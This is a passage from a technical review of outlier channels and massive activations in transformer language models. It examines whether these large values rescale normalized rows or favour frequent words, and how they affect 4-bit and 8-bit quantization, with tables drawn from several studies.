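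The arithmetic is nearly identical. Let $A$ be the sum of $\exp(s_{tj})$ over the ordinary tokens and $B$ the same quantity for the sink. Let $S$ be the summed squares of the ordinary channels and $M$ the outlier. Then

$$\text{attention left for ordinary tokens} = \frac{A}{A+B}, \qquad \text{squared length left for ordinary channels} = \frac{S}{S+M^2}.$$

This would extend the no-op account from softmax to normalization in general. Both fix the total, so the model can reduce the useful part only by assigning more of it to something harmless.

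But doing nothing is an extreme form of rescaling, in which the useful part shrinks almost to zero. In the example with 4,096 channels, an outlier would need to reach about 6,400 to shrink the others to 1% of their usual size. Outlier channels seem to have a much milder effect. If a single channel caused the kurtosis of about 1,000 in He and colleagues' 1.2-billion-parameter pre-norm model, it held about 70% of the squared length, and the other channels kept about 55% of their usual size.

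An outlier channel is also much less selective than an attention sink. Each head can attend to the sink for some tokens and not for others, but all the heads in a block receive the same normalized row, so an outlier that shrinks the row shrinks it for all of them. And because the channel is large on nearly every token, its presence alone can't distinguish the tokens on which a block should stay inactive.

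Rescaling can therefore include doing nothing, but evidence for rescaling does not show that blocks use outlier channels to switch themselves off. Massive activations fit the idea of switching off better because they nearly erase the sink token's content.

### Limiting the outliers during training

Qiu and colleagues tested their proposal on the 2-billion-parameter models described earlier. They mainly used models with gated attention, whose remaining large values were mostly in outlier channels. The table shows the largest activation and the final training loss.

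| Attention | Further change | Largest activation | Loss | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 6,000 | 1.964 | |
| Ordinary | Clip at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 | +0.006 |
| Ordinary | Clip at 100 or at 10 | Training diverged | | |
| Ordinary | Sigmoid in the feed-forward block | 1,300 | 1.975 | +0.011 |
| Gated | None | 2,800 | 1.957 | |
| Gated | Clip at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.958 | +0.001 |
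| Gated | Clip at 10 | 10 | 1.960 | +0.003 |
| Gated | Sigmoid in the feed-forward block | 800 | 1.955 | −0.002 |
| Gated | PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 | −0.003 |
| Gated | GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 | −0.006 |

Clipping replaces any activation above a limit with the limit itself. With ordinary attention, a limit of 100 made training diverge, but this model also had massive activations, so the failure doesn't show that outlier channels were necessary. With gated attention, a limit of 10 raised the loss by only 0.003, or 0.3% higher perplexity. This increase could be noise, because Qiu and colleagues don't report how much the loss varies between identical runs. The clipped model still had a lower loss than the unclipped model with ordinary attention.

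Clipping may not have prevented rescaling either. A pre-norm model can learn to keep its whole residual stream small, and an outlier of 10 among values of about 0.16 has the same effect on RMSNorm as an outlier of 64 among values of 1. The small rise in loss therefore doesn't measure how much worse the model would be without rescaling. For that, we would need to know how large the outlier channels were relative to the others, not just the largest value.

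A gentler way to limit large values is to replace the swish function in the feed-forward block with a sigmoid, which can't exceed 1. This raised the loss by 0.011 with ordinary attention but slightly lowered it with gated attention. Large values therefore seem to have helped the ordinary model mainly through their role in attention.

PreAffine offers more direct evidence for rescaling. It multiplies each channel by a learned number $\lambda_j$ before normalization:

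$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\lambda \odot x)$$

The model can then store a moderate value in a channel and enlarge it only when computing the divisor. Qiu and colleagues found a channel that the model multiplied by 7.19 before normalization and by a gain of 0.06 afterwards. These two steps largely cancel for the channel's own content, but they make sense as a way to raise the divisor for the other channels.

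The learned multiplier replaces only part of the outlier. Each row in these models has 2,048 channels, so multiplying one channel of ordinary size by 7.19 would shrink the others by only about 1%. To shrink them by 29%, that channel would also have to start out about six times as large as the others. This fits with PreAffine lowering the largest activation from 2,800 to 640 but not removing large values altogether. In the 24.6-billion-parameter model, channel 304 no longer stood out, and the largest activation fell from 1,960 to 988.

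GatedNorm gives the model a direct way to rescale. After each normalization, a small network computes a number between 0 and 1 for every channel and multiplies the channel by it:

$$y' = \sigma\big(W_{\mathrm{up}}\,\mathrm{swish}(W_{\mathrm{down}}\,y)\big)\odot y, \qquad y=\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)$$

It lowered the loss and the largest activation. In the 24.6-billion-parameter model, it also raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.8, though 0.8 of those 2.1 points came from one mathematics benchmark.

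A simpler version of GatedNorm tests the rescaling hypothesis better because it computes only one number per token, so it can shrink the whole row but can't treat channels differently. It reduced the outlier channels about as much as the full version did, while the loss stayed close to that of the model without GatedNorm. This supports the idea that outlier channels serve to rescale rows, since they shrank when the model had a direct way to rescale. It also suggests that the full version's lower loss comes from the new ability to control channels separately, not from replacing the outliers.

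### Training without a shared divisor

The title of Qiu and colleagues' paper calls outlier-driven rescaling "essential for transformer training". Their main evidence is an experiment with Dynamic Tanh, which replaces RMSNorm with

$$\mathrm{DyT}(x) = \gamma \odot \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta.$$

The number $\alpha$ is the same for all tokens, so a layer can learn an overall scale, but a large value in one channel can't shrink the others.

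The 2-billion-parameter model with Dynamic Tanh diverged unless its learning rate was as low as 0.0005, compared with 0.0043 for the RMSNorm model. Its largest activation was 73, but its loss was 2.216, compared with 1.964 for the RMSNorm model. (The paper gives the gap as 0.259, but these losses differ by 0.252.) Gated attention reduced the gap to 0.084, and adding a gate after each Dynamic Tanh layer reduced it to 0.018. Both of these gaps are relative to RMSNorm models with the same kinds of gate.

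Some of the original gap may come from the lower learning rate. When Sun, Canziani, LeCun and Zhu cut the learning rate of their 7-billion-parameter RMSNorm model to a quarter of its original value, perplexity rose from 10.1 to 11.8, a loss increase of about 0.16. Qiu and colleagues don't report an RMSNorm model trained at a learning rate of 0.0005, so we can't separate the effect of the lower learning rate from that of removing the shared divisor.

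Other researchers trained models with Dynamic Tanh at little or no cost. In the 7-billion-parameter experiments of Sun, Canziani, LeCun and Zhu, described earlier, it didn't raise perplexity. These runs may have been short, since the paper gives 100 billion training tokens in the text but lists settings that imply 10 billion. Longer runs gave similar results. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), who introduced Dynamic Tanh in *Transformers without Normalization*, trained Llama models on 200 billion tokens:

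| Model size | Loss with RMSNorm | Loss with Dynamic Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1.59 | 1.60 |
| 13 billion | 1.53 | 1.54 |
| 34 billion | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 70 billion | 1.45 | 1.45 |

These models needed some tuning. Zhu and colleagues chose the starting value of $\alpha$ separately for each model size and added a learned multiplier after the token embeddings. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of multiplier to make a 1-billion-parameter model converge. Qiu and colleagues tried several learning rates but don't say whether they used either adjustment.

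The amount of training data can also change the result. In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026), a model with 64 million parameters trained on 118 million tokens had a validation loss of 4.31 with Dynamic Tanh and 3.64 with RMSNorm. With 1 million tokens, Dynamic Tanh did better, at 6.82 against 9.32, because the RMSNorm model memorized its training data.

The results at 7 to 70 billion parameters are strong evidence that a shared divisor isn't essential for training language models. The Outlier Protected models of He and colleagues, which don't normalize the inputs to their blocks, also matched ordinary ones. Removing RMSNorm from an existing recipe without changing anything else can still do harm, and this is the best interpretation of Qiu and colleagues' experiments.

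Zhu and colleagues also explain the benefit of normalization differently. They found that LayerNorm compresses the most extreme values much more than the rest, and they consider this compression its essential contribution. Image classifiers trained without the tanh, with only the learned scale left, diverged. On this view, normalization helps by compressing outliers rather than by letting them rescale everything else.

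Models trained with OrthoAdam have few outlier channels and only slightly higher perplexity. This may not be further evidence against rescaling, because OrthoAdam may only have spread the large values over many channels, which would leave RMSNorm's divisor, and therefore the rescaling, intact.

For the same reason, rescaling can explain why a model has a large component in some direction, but not why that direction aligns with a single channel. Rescaling could therefore contribute to outlier channels alongside the Adam optimizer, which better explains the alignment.

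### Favoring frequent words

The second proposed function of outlier channels is to make the model predict common words by default. A few words make up a large part of any text, so a model with no information about the context does best by predicting a common word. Macocco and colleagues found that outlier channels in the last layer often implement this default.

Researchers gave eight models 50,000 passages of 100 words each and had them predict the next token. They then set the last layer's outlier channels to zero and measured how often the models still predicted it correctly.

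| Model | Outlier channels | Accuracy | Accuracy without them | Distinct tokens predicted | Distinct tokens without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
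| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| StableLM-2-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

When Macocco and colleagues zeroed the outlier channels, accuracy fell in five of the models and their predictions became more varied, with fewer common words. Zeroing the same number of random channels never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. When they instead kept only the outlier channels, these five models mostly predicted a few common tokens. Pythia-12B chose "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages.

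The mechanism is simple. The model's score for a word $v$, called its logit, is a sum over the channels of the last layer, and we can split it into two parts:

$$\ell_v = \sum_{j\in O} W_{vj}h_j + \sum_{j\notin O} W_{vj}h_j$$

Here $O$ is the set of outlier channels, $h_j$ is the final normalized activation in channel $j$, and $W$ is the output matrix. If $h_j$ is nearly constant, the first sum adds a nearly fixed bonus to each word's logit, and the bonus is larger for words with large entries in those channels. In Pythia-12B, the 36 outlier channels add about 5 to the logit of "the", even when the model correctly predicts a rarer word such as "States". On its own, a bonus of 5 would make "the" about 150 times as likely as a word with no bonus. The other 5,084 channels have to outweigh this bonus for the model to predict a different word.

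In this function, the outlier channels affect the prediction through their own values, not through rescaling. Macocco and colleagues zeroed values after the last normalization, just before the model multiplies them by the output matrix, so the change couldn't alter the number that any normalization divides by. Qiu and colleagues describe outlier channels as scaling factors more than direct contributors, but that description doesn't fit the last layers of these five models.

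The finding doesn't extend easily to the rest of the network. Most of the last layer's outlier channels are not outliers in earlier layers, and channels such as 304 in the 24.6-billion-parameter model are large throughout the network. OPT-13B and Gemma-2-9B have outlier channels that contribute almost nothing to the logits. StableLM-2-12B depends heavily on its outlier channels, but removing them made its predictions less varied, so they must do something else.

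Earlier research on BERT also linked outlier channels to word frequency, but it looked at input tokens, not just predicted ones. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) found that activations in BERT's outlier channels, 308 and 381, correlated with how often each input token occurs in the training data. Tokens with larger values in these channels also tended to receive more attention. When Puccetti and colleagues disabled the two channels, the columns of heavy attention on separators and punctuation disappeared.

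Removing these channels made BERT predict frequent tokens more often, the opposite of the effect in Pythia and Llama. The difference may come from the type of model, since BERT fills in missing words using text on both sides. It may also come from how the channels were removed. Puccetti and colleagues disabled them in every layer, which disrupts the attention patterns BERT uses to read the context. A model that can no longer use the context would be expected to predict common words more often.

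To test whether word frequencies cause outliers, Puccetti and colleagues trained three smaller BERT models from the same starting weights. They then measured accuracy on a language-inference task with and without each model's most damaging outlier channel.

| Training text | Accuracy | Accuracy without the channel |
|---|---|---|
| Separator after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| About a tenth as many separators | 79.2% | 47.4% |
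| Many common words replaced with rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

Making word frequencies more even nearly removed the damage, which supports a causal role for frequency. But Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that replacing words also made the text less coherent and the model worse. Using fewer separators increased the damage, so the separator's frequency can't explain the outliers by itself. The experiment measured how much the models depended on the channels, not how large the activations were.

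Word frequency can't be a general cause of outlier channels, because they also occur in image models. Puccetti and colleagues found two in a vision transformer, and disabling both lowered its accuracy on a 100-class image task from 92.5% to 84.9%. They found none in a protein model or a speech model. They suggest the reason may be these models' small vocabularies of 30 to 40 tokens, but the models also differ from BERT in many other ways.

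### Useful, or only relied upon?

Most of the evidence on word frequency comes from removing outlier channels from trained models, whose other weights have already adapted to them. The damage from removal varies widely. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that removing one channel from LLaDA-8B, which generates text by diffusion, made it repeat itself endlessly, while removing the largest channel from Llama-3.1-8B reduced accuracy only slightly.

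Further training can show whether a model needs a channel or merely relies on it. Kovaleva and colleagues found that BERT lost accuracy when they removed its outliers after fine-tuning it for a task, but recovered completely when they removed them before fine-tuning. The remaining weights could evidently take over the channels' role, at least for these tasks.

Pythia-12B's outlier channels became large before the model depended on them much. At step 4,000, its last layer already had 38 of them, but removing them lowered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. By step 64,000 it had 21, and removing them lowered accuracy by 5.4 points. We would expect this order if the channels began as a by-product that the model later came to use. The model had also begun to favor common words by step 500, when it had only one outlier channel, so it didn't need such channels to learn to do this.

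Large values return in a redesigned residual stream, which Vemula interprets as evidence that they have a function. But a by-product would also return if the redesign left its cause in place. The evidence for a function is stronger if the large values do not appear when the model has another way to perform that function. For rescaling, the version of GatedNorm with a single number per token comes closest to such a test.

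It would also help to separate a channel's effect on the divisor from the effect of its own value. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, did this for certain units in the last feed-forward block that write large values in directions the output matrix almost ignores. The final LayerNorm then shrinks the rest of the row, which makes the model less confident but rarely changes its top prediction. Stolfo and colleagues fixed each unit at its average value, once letting LayerNorm's divisor change and once holding it constant. For six such units, the effect on the loss was much smaller with the divisor held constant. For 100 random units, holding it constant made no significant difference. Trained models therefore use normalization to rescale, although these units are not outlier channels.

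Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, found the opposite result in Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters. The average direction of its residual stream is nearly constant across ordinary text and keeps most feed-forward units switched off. Removing this direction at layer 10 raised the share of clearly active units from about 1% to 9.5%. Replacing it with an equally long component in a random direction raised the share to 8.8%, even though the normalization divisor hardly changed. When the replacement was layer 18's average direction, which is very similar to layer 10's, the share was only 1.3%.

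In Phi-2, then, the constant matters because of its direction, not its effect on the divisor. It works like a bias, a fixed number added to each unit's input. This may be useful because many recent models have no bias parameters in these blocks. An outlier channel that stays at nearly the same value could also act as a bias, but Tuomi did not measure how much of the average direction lies in outlier channels.

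The method of Stolfo and colleagues would show which of these descriptions fits channel 304. If giving the channel an ordinary value harms the model only when the divisor can change, the model uses the channel to rescale. If the harm is the same with the divisor held constant, the channel's own value matters, as it does for frequent words. Either result would describe only a trained model. To find out whether training needs the channel, researchers would have to keep its share of the row's length small from the start, retune the learning rate, and see whether the loss rises by more than it varies between identical runs.

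## Which of the two makes a model hard to quantize?

Both make a model hard to quantize, but in different parts of the model and under different rounding schemes. Outlier channels reduce precision for every token in the inputs to most weight matrices. A massive activation does more damage when all tokens share one scale, and it is hardest to deal with in the feed-forward block. Standard remedies now handle outlier channels fairly well, so massive activations account for much of the loss that remains at 4 bits. However, the size of a model's outliers poorly predicts how much accuracy the model will lose when quantized.

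### Rounding with a shared scale

Engineers quantize models mainly to save memory and time. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *PrefixQuant*, ran LLaMA2-7B with 4-bit weights and 4-bit activations (W4A4), and it read prompts 2.7 times as fast as the 16-bit version. The simplest method replaces each number with an integer multiple of a fixed step. With $b$ bits, Czakó, Kertész and Szénási (2025), in *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly*, write

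$$X_{\mathrm{int}} = \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{X}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|X|}{2^{b-1}-1}.$$

The largest value sets the step $\Delta$ for every value that shares its scale. Eight bits allow 127 steps on each side of zero, and four bits allow only 7.

All the values in a tensor can share one scale, or each token or channel can have its own. A scale for each channel would suit outlier channels best, but it doesn't fit the way computers multiply matrices. If $a_t$ is the scale of token $t$ and $b_j$ the scale of the weights for output $j$, then

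$$\sum_k x_{tk}w_{kj} \approx a_t\,b_j\sum_k \hat x_{tk}\,\hat w_{kj},$$

where the hats mark integers. The hardware can add up integer products and apply the two scales once at the end. A scale for each input channel $k$ would stay inside the sum. Most hardware doesn't support this, as Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) note in *SpinQuant*.

Suppose the ordinary values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and each row has 4,096 entries. The largest ordinary value in a row is then about 3.8.

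| Outlier | Scale | 8-bit step | 4-bit step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Per token | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| Channel at 60 on every token | Per tensor or per token | 0.47 | 8.6 |
| One value of 2,600 | Per tensor | 20 | 371 |
| One value of 2,600 | Per token | 20 on that token, 0.03 on the others | 371 on that token, 0.5 on the others |

With the outlier channel at 60, 8-bit rounding leaves only five levels between −1 and 1. Per-token scales don't help, because the channel is at 60 on every token. The levels are about as far apart as they would be in 4-bit rounding without the outlier, so the other channels lose about four bits of precision. In 4-bit arithmetic, every ordinary value rounds to zero.

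The single value of 2,600 is much worse under a shared scale, because even 8-bit quantization then rounds everything below about 10 to zero on every token. Per-token scales confine the rounding error to one token, but that token is usually an attention sink. Later tokens attend to it, so errors in its key and value can still spread.

### Where the large values are

The residual stream contains values in the thousands, but these methods round the inputs to matrix multiplications. In a pre-norm model, most of those inputs come from RMSNorm. Without gains, its output has no entry larger than $\sqrt d$, or 64 for 4,096 channels. After normalization, a massive activation therefore sets an 8-bit step of at most 0.5, about the same as the outlier channel in the example. Gains can raise or lower this limit.

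The input to the down-projection, the matrix $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ at the end of the feed-forward block, is the most exposed to massive activations. This input is the product of two computed vectors, and the model does not normalize it before applying the matrix. Czakó and colleagues ran 128 tokens through LLaMA2-7B and found outlier channels mainly in the inputs to the attention projections and the first feed-forward matrices. Massive activations appeared almost only in the inputs to the down-projections, with values above 1,000 in layers 2 and 31. Layer 2 adds the massive activations to the residual stream, and layer 31 cancels them.

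They then rounded weights and activations to 4 bits, with a scale for each token, and measured the error in each multiplication. They recorded 128 inputs and set aside four that didn't fit the trend. For the rest, the error had a correlation above 0.97 with the variance of the channels' magnitudes, so uneven channels seem to explain most of the differences in error across the network. The four exceptions included the down-projections of layers 2 and 31. Their errors were far above the trend, though smaller than the uneven channels would suggest, because only a few tokens were affected.

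Chen and colleagues give massive activations a larger role. With 4-bit activations and a separate scale for each token, two of 2,048 tokens caused 94.7% of the squared error in the output of LLaMA2-7B's second layer. But massive activations form in that layer, and squared error, which isn't measured relative to each token's size, gives most weight to tokens with values thousands of times larger than the rest. The result shows that per-token scales don't remove the error, but not that those two tokens cause 94.7% of the lost accuracy.

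### Remedies for outlier channels

The oldest remedy is mixed precision. LLM.int8() keeps the outlier channels in 16 bits and the rest in 8, which works because the same channels are outliers in every text. Chen and colleagues point out that this method doesn't work for outlier tokens, because their positions change with the text.

SmoothQuant gets around the ban on per-channel scales by moving them into the weights. It divides channel $j$ of the input by $s_j$ and multiplies the matching weights by $s_j$, so the product stays the same. The usual choice is

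$$s_j = \sqrt{\frac{\max|X_j|}{\max|W_j|}},$$

which gives the channel and its weights the same peak, $\sqrt{\max|X_j|\cdot\max|W_j|}$. If an outlier channel peaks at 60, an ordinary one at 4, and the weights of both at 0.5, the new peaks are 5.5 and 1.4. The activations are now much more even, but the weights have become uneven.

That matters when the weights have only 4 bits. Liu and colleagues tested LLaMA2-7B with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations on eight reasoning tasks. SmoothQuant scored 58.9%, lower than plain rounding, which scored 62.4%. The unquantized model scored 66.9%.

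Rotation spreads a large value over all the channels without making the weights harder to quantize. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change the model's predictions if the weights rotate with it. QuaRot, a method from 2024, uses Hadamard matrices, whose entries are all $\pm 1/\sqrt d$. With $d = 4{,}096$ channels, a value of 60 in one channel contributes only $\pm 60/64$, or about $\pm 0.94$, to each channel after rotation. In the earlier example, rotation lowers the row's peak from 60 to about 5 and the 4-bit step from 8.6 to 0.7.

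In LLaMA2-7B, a random rotation lowered the kurtosis of the block inputs from over 200 in many layers to about 3. The quantized model's score still depends on which rotation is used. Liu and colleagues tried 100 random rotations with 4-bit weights and activations, and the best scored 13 points higher than the worst. Random Hadamard matrices did better on average but still varied by 6 points. SpinQuant therefore trains the rotation to minimize the quantized model's loss. With stored keys and values also quantized to 4 bits, the resulting model scored 64.0%, which is 2.9 points below the unquantized model and 25 points above SmoothQuant.

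Some of the variation may come from outlier channels that add up after rotation. *Understanding LLM Quantization through Activation-Guided Compensation and Orthogonal Residuals* (Narita and Sato, 2026) shows that $N$ outlier channels of size $L$ can produce a peak of $NL/\sqrt d$ if their contributions line up. Flipping the signs of random channels before the rotation makes this unlikely. QuaRot already did this for the residual stream, but not for the rotations inside the blocks. Adding the flips there lowered the perplexity of W4A4 Llama-3-8B from 7.45 to 7.30.

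The full method reached 7.20, compared with 7.33 for SpinQuant and 5.94 for the unquantized model. On LLaMA2-7B, the figures were 5.94, 6.06 and 5.47. So rotation makes 4-bit activations usable but doesn't remove all of the loss.

### Why rotation isn't enough for massive activations

Rotation can divide a single large value by at most $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of channels. That is enough for a channel with values around 60, but it helps much less with a value in the thousands on a token whose other entries are tiny. Chen and colleagues found that rotating the 11,008-channel input to LLaMA2-7B's second down-projection reduced peaks of over 1,500 to about 15, close to the limit of $1{,}500/\sqrt{11{,}008} \approx 14.3$. The most extreme token's peak was up to 4,161 times the median token's before rotation and still 461 times afterwards.

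A rotated row can even have a larger total error than the original. Czakó and colleagues show that if a row's outliers $o_i$ are far larger than its other entries, its largest rotated value is about

$$\max|\hat t| \approx \frac{\sum_i |o_i|}{\sqrt d}.$$

When a few massive activations dominate a row, rotation leaves the values clustered around a few fixed magnitudes, which can increase the total quantization error. Suppose a row of 11,008 entries contains 1,500 and 1,000, and the rest are negligible. Without rotation, the 4-bit step is 214, so 1,500 is represented exactly and 1,000 rounds to 1,071, for a total squared error of about 5,100. Rotation turns the row into two equal-sized groups, with magnitudes of about 23.8 and 4.8. The step falls to 3.4, but every 4.8 rounds to 3.4, and across that half of the channels the squared errors add up to about 10,200.

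Czakó and colleagues found that rotation raised the error in the two down-projections with massive activations. Chen and colleagues found that rotation cut the error in layer 2 of the same model from 54.63 to 7.88, but they measured the error in the layer's output, not in a single multiplication, so the figures aren't directly comparable. In both results, a large error remains on the tokens with massive activations.

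One response is to apply SmoothQuant's scaling and then rotate. Czakó and colleagues got the lowest error this way in most of the multiplications they tested, but they didn't measure the model's predictions. Narita and Sato later tested SmoothRot, a version of this combination, on eight Llama and Mistral models. Its perplexity was no better than QuaRot's on any of them, so a smaller error in one multiplication evidently doesn't guarantee a better model.

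Before every text, PrefixQuant instead inserts the few tokens that tend to develop massive activations, so that later tokens no longer form them. For LLaMA2-7B, the inserted tokens are a full stop, a line break and the special start token. The unquantized model computes their keys and values once, and the quantized model reuses the stored results for every text. In the second layer of LLaMA2-7B, the method reduced the error to 0.04.

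Chen and colleagues added their steps one at a time to Llama-3-8B, which has a perplexity of 6.14 before quantization. They stored keys and values in 4 bits for both columns.

| Cumulative step | 4-bit weights, 8-bit activations | 4-bit weights and activations |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding | 12.66 | 1,282 |
| Rotation | 10.88 | 24.98 |
| Search for the best rounding range | 9.08 | 11.70 |
| Prefixed tokens | 6.81 | 7.53 |
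| Fine-tuning, one layer at a time | 6.59 | 7.23 |

Rotation made by far the largest difference with 4-bit activations, as the prefixed tokens did with 8-bit activations. This fits the idea that rotation prevents most of the damage from outlier channels and that massive activations cause much of the rest. The table doesn't show exactly how much of the loss each one causes, because rotation also shrinks massive activations. The prefix also keeps the sink's stored key and value at full precision, which would help even if activations weren't rounded.

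The prefix helped most when all tokens shared one scale fixed in advance, as we would expect from the arithmetic of shared scales. In that setting, it lowered perplexity with 4-bit activations from 141 to 7.93. This kind of scale is faster because the computer doesn't have to find each token's maximum while the model runs.

### Models trained to have smaller outliers

Training a model differently could make these repairs unnecessary. To test this, He and colleagues quantized the versions of OPT-125m described earlier to 8 bits. Each training setting again keeps the changes from the ones before it, except that SOAP, which runs AdamW in rotated axes, uses the original $\epsilon$. The 8-bit column gives the mean and standard deviation over three random samples of the data used to set the rounding ranges.

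| Block | Training | Kurtosis | Perplexity, full precision | Perplexity, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | Original settings | 25.6 | 16.00 | 63.4 ± 50.1 |
| Pre-norm | No dropout | 46.7 | 15.53 | 105.9 ± 25.0 |
| Pre-norm | Higher learning rate | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 ± 10.7 |
| Pre-norm | Larger $\epsilon$ | 43.6 | 15.19 | 216.2 ± 87.5 |
| Pre-norm | SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 ± 0.12 |
| Gated attention | Original settings | 4.5 | 15.63 | 16.2 ± 0.09 |
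| Gated attention | No dropout | 28.8 | 15.08 | 18.7 ± 0.09 |
| Gated attention | Higher learning rate | 28.8 | 14.99 | 17.04 ± 0.09 |
| Gated attention | Larger $\epsilon$ | 16.0 | 14.78 | 15.54 ± 0.01 |
| Gated attention | SOAP | 16.7 | 14.65 | 15.64 ± 0.01 |
| Outlier Protected | Original settings | 3.6 | 15.64 | 16.01 ± 0.01 |
| Outlier Protected | No dropout | 7.1 | 15.15 | 15.78 ± 0.03 |
| Outlier Protected | Higher learning rate | 12.0 | 14.96 | 15.60 ± 0.01 |
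| Outlier Protected | Larger $\epsilon$ | 6.0 | 14.89 | 15.62 ± 0.02 |
| Outlier Protected | SOAP | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.87 ± 0.01 |

Every pre-norm model trained with AdamW failed when quantized to 8 bits, while the perplexity of the one trained with SOAP rose by only 1.6 points. With the Outlier Protected block, which doesn't normalize its inputs, the increase was never more than 0.73 points. With gated attention, it was 0.6 points at the original settings, but without dropout, kurtosis rose sharply and the increase grew to 3.6 points.

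He and colleagues conclude that kurtosis correlates strongly with the damage from quantization. Kurtosis separates the worst models from the best, but it doesn't reliably rank those in between. A pre-norm model with a kurtosis of 25.6 lost 47 points, while gated models with a kurtosis of 28.8 lost only 2 to 4. In the pre-norm model, a larger $\epsilon$ lowered kurtosis but made the 8-bit result much worse.

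The type of outlier may explain part of this. In the earlier example, a single value of 2,000 in a text of 1,000 tokens had the same pooled kurtosis as a channel at 63 on every token. If all tokens share a scale, the 8-bit step is 16 with the single value but only 0.5 with the channel. Gates mainly reduce massive activations, so a larger share of the gated models' kurtosis probably came from outlier channels, which do less harm at the same kurtosis. However, He et al. did not measure the two types separately.

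Kaul and colleagues compared ordinary models with models trained with both softmax-1, which lets attention heads attend to no token, and OrthoAdam, which runs Adam in rotated axes. They rounded both weights and activations in the 8-bit tests, but only weights in the 4-bit test. The table gives perplexity.

| Model | Softmax-1 and OrthoAdam | Full precision | 8-bit, one scale per tensor | 8-bit, finer scales | 4-bit weights |
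|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 130M | No | 22.89 | 28.31 | 23.07 | 680 |
| GPT-2, 130M | Yes | 22.78 | 23.10 | 22.83 | 24.0 |
| GPT-2, 350M | No | 16.37 | 19.92 | 16.50 | 118,507 |
| GPT-2, 350M | Yes | 16.31 | 16.46 | 16.33 | 17.1 |
| GPT-2, 1.4B | No | 13.44 | 15.19 | 13.68 | 3,578 |
| GPT-2, 1.4B | Yes | 13.33 | 13.43 | 13.34 | 13.6 |
| Llama2, 130M | No | 17.39 | 24.46 | 17.69 | 21.5 |
| Llama2, 130M | Yes | 17.31 | 20.11 | 17.38 | 19.7 |

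The modified GPT-2 models lost almost nothing at any setting. But with finer 8-bit scales, the ordinary models lost at most 0.3 points, so outliers mattered much less when fewer values shared a scale. Kaul and colleagues did not quantize models with only one of the two changes, so we can't tell from these results whether removing massive activations or removing outlier channels helped more.

The 4-bit collapse needs a different explanation, because the activations stayed at full precision. Kaul and colleagues found that the largest weights act on the outlier channels, and these weights widen the quantization scale they share with nearby weights. Outlier activations can also do harm without being rounded, because the effect of a weight's rounding error on the output is proportional to the activation the weight multiplies.

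The rounding method also matters. In the same 4-bit test, the perplexity of the public LLaMA2-7B rose from 7.7 to about 191,000. When Liu and colleagues rounded that model's weights to 4 bits by a plain method and its activations to 8 bits, its perplexity on another text collection rose only from 5.5 to 7.9. So 4-bit weights do not normally cause such a collapse in a model with outliers.

Qiu and colleagues tested three versions of their 24.6-billion-parameter model in a 4-bit floating-point format from NVIDIA and averaged each version's scores over 11 benchmarks. All three versions have gated attention, which had already suppressed massive activations.

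| Version | 16-bit | W4A4 | W4A4 with SmoothQuant | Smallest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated attention only | 52.71 | 50.89 | 51.23 | 1.5 |
| With PreAffine | 52.99 | 49.84 | 50.23 | 2.8 |
| With GatedNorm | 54.79 | 53.43 | 53.56 | 1.2 |

GatedNorm, which lets the model rescale a row directly, lost the least. But the version that kept its outlier channel lost only 0.3 points more, so removing that channel did little to help quantization here. One reason may be that the format gives each block of 16 values its own scale, so a large channel reduces precision only for the other values in its block.

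PreAffine halved the largest activation, but the model using it still degraded the most when quantized. PreAffine only moves large values from the residual stream into the normalization step, so a smaller peak in the residual stream doesn't guarantee that the inputs to the weight matrices are easier to round.

### Do outlier measures predict the damage?

In *Beyond Outliers* (2025), Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues tested the usual measures across six optimizers. For each model size, they compared models with the same validation loss, so the models were about equally good before quantization. They then rounded the weights and activations to 4 bits, with one scale per row, and measured average accuracy on three tasks.

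| Optimizer | 350M | 760M | 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 49.2% | 59.2% | 62.5% |
| Muon | 47.4% | 50.0% | 47.8% |
| PSGD | 50.1% | 52.1% | Not tested |
| Scion | 49.8% | 53.7% | Not tested |
| Shampoo | 53.9% | 59.3% | 63.9% |
| SOAP | 49.1% | 46.2% | Not tested |

The models trained with Shampoo had the highest max-to-median ratios and usually degraded least after rounding. Muon gave the lowest ratios, but its 1.5-billion-parameter model did far worse than the other two. Among the 760-million-parameter models, neither this ratio nor kurtosis correlated much with accuracy after rounding.

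Vlassis and colleagues explain this by following the error through the network. They measure the squared error in a layer's output relative to the squared size of the output itself, and split it into three parts:

$$R_\ell = A_\ell + B_\ell + C_\ell$$

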